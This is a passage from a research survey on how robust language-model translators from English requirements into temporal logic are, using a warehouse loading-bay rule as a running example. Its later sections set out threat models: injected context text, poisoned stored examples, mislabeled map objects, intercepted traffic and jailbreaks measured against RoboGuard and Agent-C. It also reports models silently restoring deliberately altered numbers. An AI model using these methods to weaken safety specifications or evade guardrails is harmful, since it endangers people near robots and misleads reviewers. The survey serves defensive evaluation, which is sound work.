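Together they imply G(overheat → (¬bay W clear)), so an overheating battery keeps the robot out of the bay. Suppose the first sentence is paraphrased as "Whenever a battery overheats, the siren must go off at once", and the translator returns G(overheat → siren). This formula is correct except for the new name, but the two formulas together no longer keep the robot out. Both are satisfied by a trace in which a battery overheats and *siren* becomes true at state 0, *alarm* is never true, and the robot enters the bay at state 1 without an all-clear.

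Drift of this kind can only weaken a set of formulas, so the drifted set permits everything the original did and often more. This is because any trace that satisfies the original set also satisfies the drifted set once *siren* is added to exactly those states where *alarm* is true, whichever occurrences of *alarm* the translator renamed.

Giving one device two names can also hide contradictions. Suppose a siren must sound when a battery overheats but stay silent during maintenance, and a battery will overheat during maintenance at some point. These requirements conflict, but if the translator calls the siren *alarm* in one formula and *siren* in another, a satisfiability checker accepts a trace in which *alarm* is true and *siren* is false, which is impossible for a single device.

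Tests on single sentences don't show whether a translator names propositions consistently across a specification. One of V7's formulas for the request sentences uses the proposition *granted*, while the other two use *grant*, and Andresel and colleagues reasonably accept all three. In a larger specification, though, *grant* and *granted* would be unrelated conditions. Newcomb and Ochoa similarly found that some models, instead of negating the proposition for "connection successful", created another for "connection unsuccessful", and the logic allows both to be true at once.

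Newcomb and Ochoa suggest giving the model a list of propositions in advance, which should largely prevent drift if the model can use only those names. A grounding step can also repair drift by linking both names to the same condition. But if the warehouse has a separate siren and alarm, merging them would be a mistake.

### Paraphrase tests in Lean and SQL

In *Evaluating NL2SQL via SQL2NL*, Safarzadeh, Oroojlooyjadid and Roth (2025) generated paraphrases of database questions from the correct SQL query, so that each paraphrase would still refer to the right tables and columns. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* reports that this lowered LLaMA-70B's accuracy by around ten percentage points and caused larger relative declines in smaller models.

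Those results prompted Moore and Shah to run the same test on mathematical statements in Isabelle and Lean. They also wrote the rewordings from the formal text, but most scores went up. The table shows how often the model's first output compiled, meaning the proof language's software accepted it.

| Translator and target language | Original English | GPT-4o-mini's rewording | Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rewording |
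|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Isabelle | 12.3% | 20.9% | 13.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Lean | 9.7% | 7.3% | 7.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Isabelle | 10.7% | 12.7% | 8.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Lean | 37.5% | 45.3% | 47.2% |

Moore and Shah's study doesn't show that rewording made the models more or less accurate, because neither of its scores, compilation rate and BLEU, tests correctness. A statement can compile and still be the wrong theorem. Moore and Shah conclude that the models are sensitive to paraphrase, and the compilation rates support that in a limited sense. When Claude's rate on Lean rises from 37.5% to 47.2%, at least 9.7% of the statements must have gone from failing to compiling. The number of changes could be much higher if other statements went the opposite way, but only item-by-item results would show that.

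In their SQL study, Tu and colleagues used much stronger models: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1. They altered questions with surface noise, such as typos, random capitals and misplaced spaces, and with what they call linguistic variation, which includes changing tense and inflection, translating the question into Chinese, and translating it into Chinese and back. They had the models write queries either in a single pass or as agents that could query the database, look at the results and try again.

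The models coped well with several of the changes. Surface noise did more damage in the single-pass setting, and linguistic variation did more in the agentic one. This may be because an agent can look up a misspelled name in the database, whereas a misunderstood question may still produce a query that runs without errors. But the two settings also used different questions, 200 from an easy benchmark and 135 from a hard one, and Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the settings aren't directly comparable. With 135 questions, a single accuracy score near 50% has a margin of error of about eight points either way.

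Some of these edits wouldn't be valid for LTL. Tu and colleagues treat a change of tense as harmless, which works for a question about past traffic accidents. In a requirement, however, "if the alarm has sounded" and "if the alarm sounds" can require different formulas. Their inflection edits also produce phrases like "the two most commoner causes", which test robustness to bad grammar more than robustness to paraphrase.

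Robotics researchers had earlier reported similar problems with actions instead of formulas. In *Highlighting the Safety Concerns of Deploying LLMs/VLMs in Robotics*, Wu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) reworded instructions for VIMA, a model that controls a simulated robot arm, and its success rate fell by an average of 19.4 percentage points. On a task where the robot had to pick things up in order and then put them back, the rate fell from 48% to between 9% and 16%. However, GPT-4-Turbo judged whether the rewordings kept the original content and rejected most of those with new nouns or adjectives, so invalid rewordings may explain part of the drop.

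### Many wordings, but no consistency score

The benchmark of 1,475 formulas with four wordings each is the closest LTL equivalent to SoLT, but it can't measure symbol drift because every wording keeps names like prop_1. SoLT's results apply most directly to translators that invent their own proposition names and handle several requirements at once. Its puzzles contain no temporal operators, so the results provide little guidance on whether a model will recognize "until", "unless" or "once" in an unfamiliar sentence.

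For each of five models, Bayat and colleagues estimated how the odds of a correct translation depend on sentence length and on several measures of the formula's complexity, holding the other factors fixed. One measure was the size of the automaton that accepts exactly the traces satisfying the formula. An increase of one standard deviation in automaton size was associated with 56% lower odds of success, compared with 9% lower odds for the same increase in sentence length. Most of the difficulty seems to come from the formula, but length is only one simple property of the wording, and two sentences of the same length can differ greatly in clarity.

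The study reports only mean accuracy, which doesn't show how often rewording a sentence changes whether it is translated correctly. Claude Opus 4.7 translated 67.7% of the sentences correctly without examples. Each formula has four wordings, so the model's all-variants accuracy (the share of formulas for which it translated all four correctly) could be anywhere from 0% to 67.7%. Grouping the existing outputs by formula would give the exact figure.

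## Irrelevant clauses and small changes of meaning

A robust translator should return the same formula when someone adds a distractor, which is text that shouldn't affect the formula. It should also return the correct new formula when an edit changes the meaning, such as replacing "stay out of" with "stay in". Consistency alone is not enough, because a translator that turns every sentence into the same formula is perfectly consistent but useless, since it ignores changes of meaning.

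### Stability and sensitivity

Each requirement needs its own score. Let f be the translator and φ the reference formula for an original sentence. Each score covers only the original sentences that f translates correctly.

- Stability is the share of distractor versions s⁺ for which f(s⁺) ≡ φ.
- Sensitivity is the share of edited versions s′ for which f(s′) ≡ φ′, where φ′ is the reference formula for the edited sentence and is not equivalent to φ.

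Suppose a translator gets 80 of 100 requirements right. With a distractor added, it still gets 76 of those 80 right, so its stability is 95%. After an edit that changes the meaning, it gets only 40 of the 80 right, so its sensitivity is 50%. Both scores should be reported, because their average can hide a complete failure on one of them. A translator that never changes its output scores 100% on stability and 0% on sensitivity, which gives the same average as scoring 50% on both.

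Testers should also record how many of the failures returned φ, the formula for the unedited sentence. If 30 of the 40 did, the translator's main problem is insensitivity to the edits. As in a paraphrase test, testers should rerun the original sentences as a baseline.

*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) provides an extreme example from deductive reasoning, without translation. Islam, Ameen and Hamid gave sixteen open-weight models a short chain of "if X then Y" rules and up to 128 irrelevant ones. Gemma 3 27B answered every question correctly, even with all 128 irrelevant rules present. In another test, an added premise contradicted a step in the chain, which changed the expected answer from "True" to "Indeterminate". Gemma never gave that answer. The scoring is harsh, since the prompt didn't say what to answer when premises conflict, and in classical logic contradictory premises imply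 everything. Even so, the first test alone would not have revealed this failure.

### Kinds of distractor

The table adds five kinds of distractor to the loading-bay sentence. The wrong formulas are illustrations of what could happen, not recorded outputs.

| Kind | Added text | Possible wrong formula | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background fact | "The bay is on the north side." | G(alarm → (¬bay W clear)) ∧ G north | strengthening |
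| Rationale | "This is because forklifts may be moving." | G((alarm ∧ forklifts) → (¬bay W clear)) | weakening |
| Past or quoted instruction | "The old manual said to stay out only while the alarm was sounding." | G(alarm → ¬bay) | both |
| Temporal words without a requirement | "The supervisor's office was always upstairs until it eventually moved." | G(alarm → (¬bay U clear)) | strengthening |
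| Another proposition | "The battery light is next to the alarm." | G((alarm ∨ battery) → (¬bay W clear)) | strengthening |

The rationale is the most worrying of these, because if the translator turns the reason for the rule into a condition, the robot may enter the bay during an alarm whenever no forklift is moving.

Some sentences look like distractors but do affect the formula. "The alarm also sounds during the Monday test" is a background fact. Add "when deliveries continue as usual", and it becomes an exception:

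G((alarm ∧ ¬test) → (¬bay W clear))

"A supervisor responds to every alarm" could be reassurance, or it could be an assumption about the environment that belongs in the formula:

G(alarm → F clear) → G(alarm → (¬bay W clear))

This version is weaker because it places no duty on the robot in any trace where some alarm never gets a response. A tester who labels such a sentence irrelevant may mark a defensible formula wrong. Definitions matter too. Quansah and Bonnah treat the description of each proposition as part of the input, because without it a translator can't know which symbol stands for, say, sensor calibration. In the warehouse, a definition of *bay_clear* would stop the translator from confusing that condition with the supervisor's all-clear, even though the definition may look like background.

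Translators already have trouble with real exceptions. One requirement in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* allows manual override except during two conditions, EMCON and HERO. Only about five of the six models' 30 attempts at it were right. GPT-5-mini wrote

G((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p)

where *a* means that a certain control mode is active, *e* and *h* are the two conditions, and *p* means that override is permitted. The formula requires permission when neither condition holds, but it doesn't forbid override when one does. Across all 15 requirements in the study, the most common fault was leaving out part of the requirement, with 32 cases. Developers who train a translator to ignore more text could therefore improve its stability and make this problem worse.

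### Edits that should change the formula

The first four edits below start from the loading-bay sentence. The last starts from "Whenever the alarm sounds, stay out of the loading bay for the next ten time steps". The final column gives the error if the translator ignores the edit and returns the formula for the original sentence.

| Edit | New wording | Formula before | Formula after | Error if ignored |
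|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "stay in the loading bay" | G(alarm → (¬bay W clear)) | G(alarm → (bay W clear)) | both |
| Operator | "for good" replaces "until a supervisor gives the all-clear" | G(alarm → (¬bay W clear)) | G(alarm → G ¬bay) | weakening |
| Order | "Whenever a supervisor gives the all-clear, stay out of the loading bay until the alarm sounds" | G(alarm → (¬bay W clear)) | G(clear → (¬bay W alarm)) | both |
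| Scope | "Until a supervisor gives the all-clear, stay out of the loading bay whenever the alarm sounds" | G(alarm → (¬bay W clear)) | (alarm → ¬bay) W clear | strengthening |
| Time bound | "twenty" replaces "ten" | G(alarm → G[0,10] ¬bay) | G(alarm → G[0,20] ¬bay) | weakening |

The last row uses the time-bounded operators of signal temporal logic. With discrete time steps, ordinary LTL can express them by repeating X. For example, G[0,2] ¬bay becomes ¬bay ∧ X ¬bay ∧ X X ¬bay.

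Like a paraphrase, an edited sentence is a fair test only if it has one accepted reading. Replacing "until" with "unless" is therefore risky, as the aerospace requirement from Ma and colleagues showed. Moving a phrase can also leave the meaning ambiguous. Fushimi and colleagues' test sentences include both "Reach B within 10 seconds while avoiding A" and "Within 10 seconds, reach B while avoiding A". The second wording makes it easier to apply the time limit to the avoidance as well, but it doesn't force that reading.

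### When a model restores the familiar original

The most thorough test of both demands comes from mathematics, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. Gui, Yang and Shi (2026) had models translate English theorems and their proofs into Lean 4, a language in which software can check proofs. They used 244 competition and course problems from the miniF2F benchmark and 500 from the MATH-500 benchmark.

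For the stability test, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B each rewrote every theorem and proof once freely and once as numbered steps. For the sensitivity test, Gui and colleagues made 2,637 small edits. Each edit either changed a number or reversed a symbol (≤ to ≥, for example) in the theorem or proof, or deleted the reasoning behind a proof step but kept its conclusion.

Many edits deliberately made the text false. For example, where a proof says "from 2x + 3 = 17 we get 2x = 14", the edited version might say 2x = 16. A faithful translation keeps the 16 so Lean can detect the mistake, while a model that writes 14 has silently corrected it. Gemini-2.5-Flash labeled each output faithful, reverted or unclear, where "unclear" means neither the new nor the old content was identifiable. A person checked 150 of these labels, and two looked wrong.

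The seven translators were four small theorem-proving models, the general-purpose Gemini-3.1-Pro, and two systems built for translating proofs, ProofBridge and ProofFlow. The table gives their results on miniF2F. A translation counts as fully correct if Lean accepts it and the judge finds that both theorem and proof match the English. The last two columns leave out unclear outputs.

| Model | Fully correct, original | Fully correct, four paraphrases | Followed a number edit in the proof | Kept the gap after a deletion |
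|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover-RL-1.7B | 9.4% | 8.6–11.5% | 7.3% | 42.6% |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B | 19.3% | 16.0–19.7% | 5.3% | 18.5% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 1.2% | 7.4–12.7% | 8.3% | 25.0% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 1.2% | 2.5–4.1% | 10.1% | 37.1% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 17.2% | 18.9–22.5% | 4.1% | 21.4% |
| ProofBridge | 21.3% | 17.6–19.7% | 39.4% | 13.6% |
| ProofFlow | 9.0% | 6.1–9.8% | 32.6% | 28.6% |

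Paraphrasing helped some models and hurt others, and it moved ProofBridge from first place to behind Gemini. Most of this variation was probably due to chance. When Gui and colleagues sampled eight outputs per input from ProofBridge, two outputs for the same text disagreed on correctness 18.4% of the time, compared with 20.1% for outputs from different styles. In the three models they tested this way, across both datasets, changing the style added only 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points of disagreement.

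The edits gave a much clearer result. On MATH-500, the five models not built for the task followed between 2.9% and 6.6% of number edits in proofs, compared with 41.4% for ProofBridge and 24.4% for ProofFlow. The figures for symbol edits were similar. When an edit changed "Rewrite 4 as 2²" to "Rewrite 4 as 5²" in one proof, ProofBridge still wrote 4 = 2². The smallest Kimina model seems best at preserving gaps, but mainly because it often left the whole proof empty. Its score falls to 12.9% when the empty proofs are excluded.

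Some of these percentages depend heavily on the exclusion of unclear outputs. Gemini's 4.1% is three faithful outputs out of 73, with another 168 excluded as unclear. Outputs were often unclear because a model finished the proof with an automated command that didn't write out the number. Gemini rarely followed the edit, but it visibly restored the old number in only about 29% of all cases.

Gui and colleagues attribute the restorations to a bias from training on well-formed proofs, which leads models to fill in what fits the theorem and the surrounding text. The instructions may have contributed, since the models were told to write Lean code that compiles, and a faithful translation of a false step often doesn't. Translators to temporal logic are under less pressure to restore the original. "Stay in the loading bay" may be a strange response to an alarm, but its formula is as well-formed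 and satisfiable as the original one.

A requirement is also more like a theorem than a proof, so the edits to theorems are the closer comparison. The next table shows how often the judge found that the Lean theorem matched the English one it was given, across all outputs on miniF2F.

| Model | Original | Four paraphrases | Number changed in the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover-RL-1.7B | 38.1% | 39.3–43.9% | 14.1% |
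| Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B | 74.2% | 63.1–69.7% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 57.4% | 58.2–66.0% | 35.7% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 50.8% | 46.7–52.9% | 26.0% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 82.0% | 78.3–81.1% | 28.2% |
| ProofBridge | 71.3% | 69.7–71.3% | 57.7% |
| ProofFlow | 42.2% | 39.3–56.6% | 33.5% |

Gemini did best in the first two columns, but after the edit it was right about half as often as ProofBridge, a fine-tuned version of the smallest Kimina model. Where the judge could identify the number, Gemini had restored the original number 77% of the time. It may have remembered these public problems, or worked out what the number had to be for the theorem to hold.

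Memorization could cause the same failure in temporal logic. "Every request is eventually granted" is a textbook requirement, with the formula G(request → F granted). If the sentence is changed to "Some request is never granted", the correct formula is F(request ∧ G ¬granted). A translator that returned the familiar formula instead would give the negation of the sentence's meaning. Tools that retrieve similar examples, as LTLGuard does, may be especially vulnerable, because the stored example closest to an edited sentence is likely to be the unedited one.

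### Evidence on distractors

In *Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), Hoppe, Ilievski and Kalo tested translation into first-order logic with distractors and negations. A model translated a short text and a question, and a theorem prover worked out the answer. The researchers added one, two or four irrelevant sentences at the start of the text, to avoid separating pronouns from the nouns they refer to. These were encyclopedia facts, logical statements such as "All dresses are clothes", or tautologies such as "True is not false". In a separate test, they added a "not" that reversed the answer.

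GPT-4o-mini, the strongest of the seven models, answered 84% of the original questions correctly. Its accuracy fell to 82% with added encyclopedia facts, 79% with tautologies and 73% with logical statements. With the added "not", it fell to 64%, where guessing would give 50%. The negation test used a smaller and more balanced set of questions, so the 64% isn't strictly comparable with the other scores.

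The two kinds of change caused different errors. Distractors mostly led to invalid syntax, because the models tried to formalize the extra sentences, some of which needed symbols that the prompt's syntax lacked. Adding "not" didn't make the formulas more likely to be malformed, but more of them had the wrong meaning. Restricting a translator's output to valid LTL would prevent the syntax errors but not the errors in meaning. The encyclopedia facts had little effect, apparently because the models didn't try to formalize them, so a test that used only such facts could make a translator look more robust than it is.

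Distractors from reasoning tests don't carry over directly to requirements, because every rule added to a requirements document is another requirement. In a puzzle, "All dresses are clothes" is irrelevant because the answer doesn't depend on it, and a model may safely translate it anyway. *Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic* (Morishita, Morio and colleagues, 2023) creates difficult distractors by rearranging a fact that the proof needs, so that (A ∧ B) → C becomes (A ∧ C) → B. For the loading bay, the rearranged rule might be "Whenever a supervisor gives the all-clear, stay out until the alarm sounds". It would be a distractor only if the text made clear that the rule wasn't in force, for example by quoting it from an old manual.

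Similar wording also misled a newer model in a shared task on syllogisms, arguments with two premises and a conclusion. In *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each argument in a standard form, such as "All A are B", for a fixed program to check. In two of the four subtasks, the text included irrelevant premises, and the system also had to pick out the relevant ones. It chose the wrong premises in 16 of 190 English cases, and Muhamad and colleagues attribute most of these errors to premises that overlap or repeat each other. In one example, which looks more serious, the system needed the premise that all triangles are three-sided figures but chose one saying that some isosceles triangles are, which can't replace a statement about all triangles.

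With texts in several languages, the system judged the validity of every argument correctly when there were no irrelevant premises, but only 90.6% when there were. This comparison is rough because the arguments differed. In some of the errors, Gemini selected a distractor and left out the relevant premise while rewriting the argument in English, before the program checked the result. A translator that first simplifies a requirement and then converts it to LTL with fixed rules could fail in the same way.

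In broader tests, the damage depends heavily on the task. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added irrelevant material to eleven benchmarks, none of them about translation into logic. Gemini-2.5-Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with random documents, 62.5 with unrelated chat history and 48.0 with distractors written to resemble the question. The last kind lowered its score by only 4.5 points on a mathematics competition, but from 84 to 33 on a test that required combining facts from several documents. Distractors may therefore harm a translator more when it has to find requirements in a long document than when it receives one sentence at a time. Gemini-2.5-Pro is no longer a current model, and the newer open-weight models that Islam and colleagues tested mostly coped well with 32 irrelevant rules. But those rules shared no terms with the relevant ones, which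 makes them easy to ignore.

A literature search found no published test of how adding irrelevant text to requirements affects their translation into temporal logic, and so none that also tests edits that change the requirements' meaning.

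## Inputs crafted to make the translator fail

Tests with paraphrases and distractors usually fix their inputs in advance and report an average. In an adversarial test, a person or a program instead searches for an input that makes the translator fail, often using earlier results to choose the next attempt, and stops when one is found or the budget runs out. The score is the share of requirements for which the search found a failure, and it means little unless the budget is also reported. Nobody seems to have published such a test for a translator into temporal logic, so evidence must come from related problems.

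### What a budget does to a small failure rate

Suppose a translator fails on 5% of the valid rewordings of a requirement, and an attacker tries 20 of them. If the attempts are independent, the translator gets all 20 right with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the attacker has about a 64% chance of finding at least one failure. For a failure rate p and k independent attempts, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

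| Attempts | Chance of at least one failure if p = 5% | If p = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

Both columns could describe the same translator. If it fails 5% of the time but only one in five of those errors helps the attacker, the right-hand column applies.

Real attempts are rarely independent, which can raise or lower these figures. Repeating a sentence gains nothing if the translator always returns the same formula for it. Failures also tend to cluster in certain requirements. If one requirement in twenty fails on every wording and the rest never fail, the average failure rate is 5%, and the chance of success against a randomly chosen requirement stays at 5% however many wordings the attacker tries. If half the requirements have a failure rate of 10% and the other half never fail, the average is the same, but 20 attempts succeed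 44% of the time. Any variation in failure rates between requirements lowers the chance of success over repeated attempts, because the chance that all k attempts fail, (1 − p)ᵏ, is a convex function of p, so its average over unequal failure rates is higher than its value at the average rate.

An attacker who learns from earlier attempts can do better than 64%. If moving a clause to the front produces a strange formula, for example, the next ten attempts can all move that clause. An attacker who can choose among a hundred requirements needs to target only the one that is easiest to get mistranslated. But the attacker must be able to tell which attempts worked. A tester with a reference formula can run an equivalence checker after every attempt, while an outsider who sees only the warehouse robot may have to wait for the next alarm to find out.

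### Which text the attacker controls

A threat model specifies which text an attacker controls, what they know, how many attempts they get and what counts as success. The table shows four kinds of text that could affect the loading-bay formula.

| Text | Who might control it | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction | Whoever writes the requirement | The wording leads the translator to the wrong operator or scope |
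| A document in context | The author of a manual or delivery note that the system reads with the instruction | The translator treats background text as an exception to the rule |
| Object names | Anyone who can label items or places on the robot's map | The grounding step links "all-clear" to the wrong condition |
| Stored examples | Anyone whose translations enter the example store | The translator copies a wrong formula for similar sentences |

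In the last three rows, the person giving the instruction is honest and somebody else interferes. In the first row, the attacker is the person who writes the requirement. That person has a reason to make the translator fail when other people have to approve the English, since otherwise they could simply ask for what they want. For example, a contractor might submit a sentence that reviewers read as a strict safety rule but that the translator turns into a weaker one.

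Language models often receive instructions together with text from other sources. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) examines LLaMAR, a planning system for teams of robots. Its planner, actor and verifier modules all read one shared prompt, which contains the operator's instructions and the robots' observations and memory. Text that one robot picks up from its surroundings could therefore also influence its teammates. The paper studies planners, not translators, but a translator that reads maps or manuals alongside the instruction could in principle be influenced in the same way.

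Some attacks bypass the translator. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey of security threats, describes an attacker who intercepts the traffic between a robot and a remote language model. The attacker alters the text that the model reads by changing what the robot sends. The attacker could also change the reply, replacing a correct formula after translation. No improvement in the translator would prevent the second attack.

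### What the attacker wants

Attackers differ in which errors they can use. Suppose the loading-bay sentence ends with "and never block the fire exit", and let *exit* mean that the robot is blocking it. The correct formula is then

G(alarm → (¬bay W clear)) ∧ G ¬exit

| Aim | Example of a wrong result | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Any error | G(alarm → (¬bay U clear)) ∧ G ¬exit | Synthesis may fail, and the robot stays idle |
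| Weakening error | (alarm → (¬bay W clear)) ∧ G ¬exit | The robot may enter the bay during later alarms |
| Dropped constraint | G(alarm → (¬bay W clear)) | The robot may block the fire exit |
| Wrong grounding | The correct formula, with *clear* linked to the absence of pallets | The robot returns without the supervisor's approval |

Causing any error at all is an attacker's easiest aim, and it is enough for someone who wants to stop work in the warehouse. Someone who wants the robot to do something forbidden needs an error that permits the action and goes unnoticed. A test that counts every error as a success therefore overstates the risk of forbidden actions.

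Dropping a whole requirement always weakens the formula or leaves it equivalent, but dropping a condition can strengthen it. If the rule exempts the Monday test and the translator leaves out the exemption, the robot has to stay out of the bay more often than the requirement demands. Wrong grounding is easy to miss because the lifted formula is still correct, so a test that checks only lifted formulas would score the translation as fully correct.

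### Mistranslated requests and harmful requests

A translator test should look for legitimate requests that receive the wrong formula. Attacks on robots and chatbots more often start with a harmful request and try to get the system to carry it out. The correct translation of "At some point, be in the loading bay while the alarm is sounding" is F(alarm ∧ bay), although the request is dangerous, and another component has to refuse it. Returning F(¬alarm ∧ bay) would be safer in this case, but it would be a mistranslation and would hide the dangerous request from anyone reviewing the formulas later.

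Language models may well make such silent corrections. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) describes Monty, a tool that has a language model write several candidate assertions from an English description and then selects one. On the main dataset, Monty succeeded 89.7% of the time with GPT-oss and 75.7% with Qwen2.5-Coder. It did worse on misleading or incorrect descriptions, especially with Qwen2.5-Coder, and the paper suggests the models are biased toward assertions that look valid. Gui and colleagues found similar behavior in Lean, where models often restored numbers the researchers had deliberately changed.

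Attacks that make the translator produce a wrong formula and requests to do harm need separate scores. A safeguard that blocks every harmful request may not prevent wrong translations of honest users' sentences, and an accurate translator will correctly formalize a harmful request.

### A review of the gap

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safety rules for agents (language models that plan and take actions). They report that adversarial evaluation of verification and enforcement systems is "systematically absent from the literature". They also warn that attackers could make a translation component write incorrect specifications, but they cite a general survey of AI safety for this, not an experiment.

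The review is weak evidence about translators in particular. It includes NL2LTL and nl2spec, but three of its authors later repeated the screening and all judged both papers out of scope because neither involves an agent that makes plans. The main search covered English-language papers in six databases from May 20 to 29, 2026, and a single reviewer selected the studies. Repeating the search in September turned up 11 relevant papers the review had missed, ten of which had been available in May, but only 13 of the original 38.

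Some enforcement systems have been tested adversarially, so "systematically absent" is too strong for them. In its comparison of safety systems, the review credits LlamaFirewall with an adversarial evaluation. It marks Agent-C as not addressing the issue, although Agent-C's developers did run adversarial tasks. RoboGuard, a safeguard for robots that its developers attacked in several ways, isn't among the 38 studies. Elsewhere, Dantas and colleagues make the narrower claim, which holds up better, that the field lacks adversarial tests of the whole path from an English requirement to an enforced formula.

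Later work hasn't filled this gap for translators. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (October 2026) reports that putting a request into another language changed up to 12.1% of a guard's verdicts, but a guard outputs a verdict on whether to allow something, not a formula.

### Changing a stored example

One published observation does involve a change to text that an LTL translator reads. It is the test in which Andresel and colleagues changed the formula stored with one of LTLGuard's examples, and the translation of "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually" changed to match. In one case, the output went from the reference formula, G(¬(a ∧ b) → F c), to

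G(¬(a ∧ b) → X F c)

which requires *c* at a strictly later state. In another it became

G(¬(a ∧ b) → (¬(a ∧ b) U c))

which requires *c* before *a* and *b* are next true together.

Andresel and colleagues present this as a useful feature because it lets a company teach the tool its preferred reading of an ambiguous phrase. They tried it on one sentence and report no success rate. Both new formulas are stronger than the reference, and somebody might reasonably intend either reading. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model would copy a formula that plainly contradicts the sentence or weakens the requirement.

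Still, such an attack would be hard to spot. The user's sentence is unchanged, so checking it for suspicious wording would find nothing. The store contains lifted sentences, so one bad entry could affect requirements with the same structure, whether they concern alarms, pumps or payments. LTLGuard also allows for adding examples over time. If a company added its users' corrections without review, any user could change how the tool translates other people's requirements.

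### Keeping untrusted text away from the formula

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, which checks the plans that a language model makes for a robot. RoboGuard is meant to prevent attacks on the formula by controlling what the translator reads. The designer gives it general safety rules in English, such as not harming people. The translator, a second language model (GPT-4o in the experiments), reads these rules, a description of the robot's possible actions and a map that lists places and objects by name. It then writes LTL constraints for the current surroundings. The user's prompt goes only to the planning model, not to the translator.

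A program turns the constraints into an automaton and runs the proposed plan through it. If the automaton accepts the plan, the robot may carry it out. Otherwise, RoboGuard falls back on the safety specification. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the resulting plan satisfies the constraints, but this guarantee covers only the constraints that GPT-4o wrote.

The researchers tested the system with ten phrasings of each of seven harmful requests in three kinds of simulated environment, making 210 attempts per attack. Prompts from an automated attack program got the planner to produce the harmful behavior 92.3% of the time without RoboGuard and succeeded 2.3% of the time with it. The researchers then let the program attack the guarded robot directly, with 15 queries per attack and different amounts of inside information.

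| What the attacker could see | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| RoboGuard's inputs and outputs | 2.5% |
| The state of the map | 2.9% |
| RoboGuard's constraints | 3.8% |
| The internal state of RoboGuard and the map | 5.2% |

Attacks succeed more often with greater access, but the first and last rows differ by only about six attempts out of 210, which could be chance. Fifteen queries is also a small number for an automated attack, and the study doesn't show how the success rate would change with more.

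The failures happened when GPT-4o didn't write an appropriate constraint. Some situations required it to infer, for instance, that a hammer can be a weapon. These were translation failures in a broad sense, but the attacker didn't cause them by misleading the translator, which never received the attacker's text. The attack program searched for harmful plans that the existing constraints didn't rule out. In a separate comparison, removing GPT-4o's step-by-step reasoning before it wrote the constraints raised the attack success rate from 4.3% to 12.8%.

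An attacker could still mislead GPT-4o through the object names in the map it receives as input. Attackers in the study could at most view the map, not change it. In one demonstration with a physical robot, RoboGuard wrote no constraint about people until the robot found a person and added them to the map. If the map had labeled the person as something else, nothing in it would have prompted GPT-4o to write that constraint. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that a badly compromised map would cause safety failures, and they leave that problem to safeguards on the robot's perception.

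An attacker has even less influence over the formula in Agent-C, because people write the rules in its main experiments. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues built it for customer service agents that call software tools (*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, 2025). A typical rule requires the agent to identify a customer before looking up an order, and the order to belong to that customer. Each time the agent proposes a call, a solver checks whether the call would break a rule, given the earlier calls. If so, Agent-C makes the agent generate a different call.

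The researchers wrote 17 adversarial tasks for a retail setting and 17 for an airline, in which a simulated customer tries to get something the rules forbid. The table gives the share of tasks in which the agent broke the rules and completed the harmful goal.

| Agent | Retail, no enforcement | Airline, no enforcement | Either setting, with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.4% | 11.8% | 0% |
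| GPT-5 | 3.9% | 2.0% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, since persuasion cannot get the agent to take an action if the rules forbid it and the solver checks every call. The experiment tests enforcement well, but it doesn't measure mistranslation because the customers made harmful requests against fixed rules.

Kamath and colleagues came closer to testing a translator when they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the retail rules from the English policy. With these rules, an agent running on Qwen3-8B followed the policy in every ordinary retail task and completed as many tasks as it did with the handwritten rules. The ordinary tasks do test some of the rules, since the same agent broke the policy in about three quarters of them without enforcement. But they may never test a rule that only a dishonest customer would try to break. Kamath and colleagues don't report running the 17 adversarial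 retail tasks with the generated rules, a test that would show whether the translation had left gaps a customer could exploit. Attacking the translation itself would also require tampering with the policy text.

### Learning to write text that translators get wrong

The closest template for a real search for such inputs comes from translation between human languages. Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to rewrite English text so that translation programs would handle it badly. The model wrote several versions of each passage, two programs translated them into Italian, and another program estimated the translation quality. Versions that lowered the estimated quality earned a higher reward, with adjustments for grammar, length and similarity to the original. Training then made the model more likely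 to produce rewrites like those that had scored above other versions of the same passage.

The trained model lowered average translation quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.63 to 0.48 on the passages used in training and from 0.74 to 0.54 on a set it hadn't seen. Asking the untrained model for text that is hard to translate left quality on the training passages at 0.64. Ten German speakers rated translations into German, which was not used in training. Their average rating was 56.5 out of 100 for the original passages and 41.3 for the rewritten ones. They found the rewritten English somewhat less natural (60.0, compared with 67.1) but almost as grammatical.

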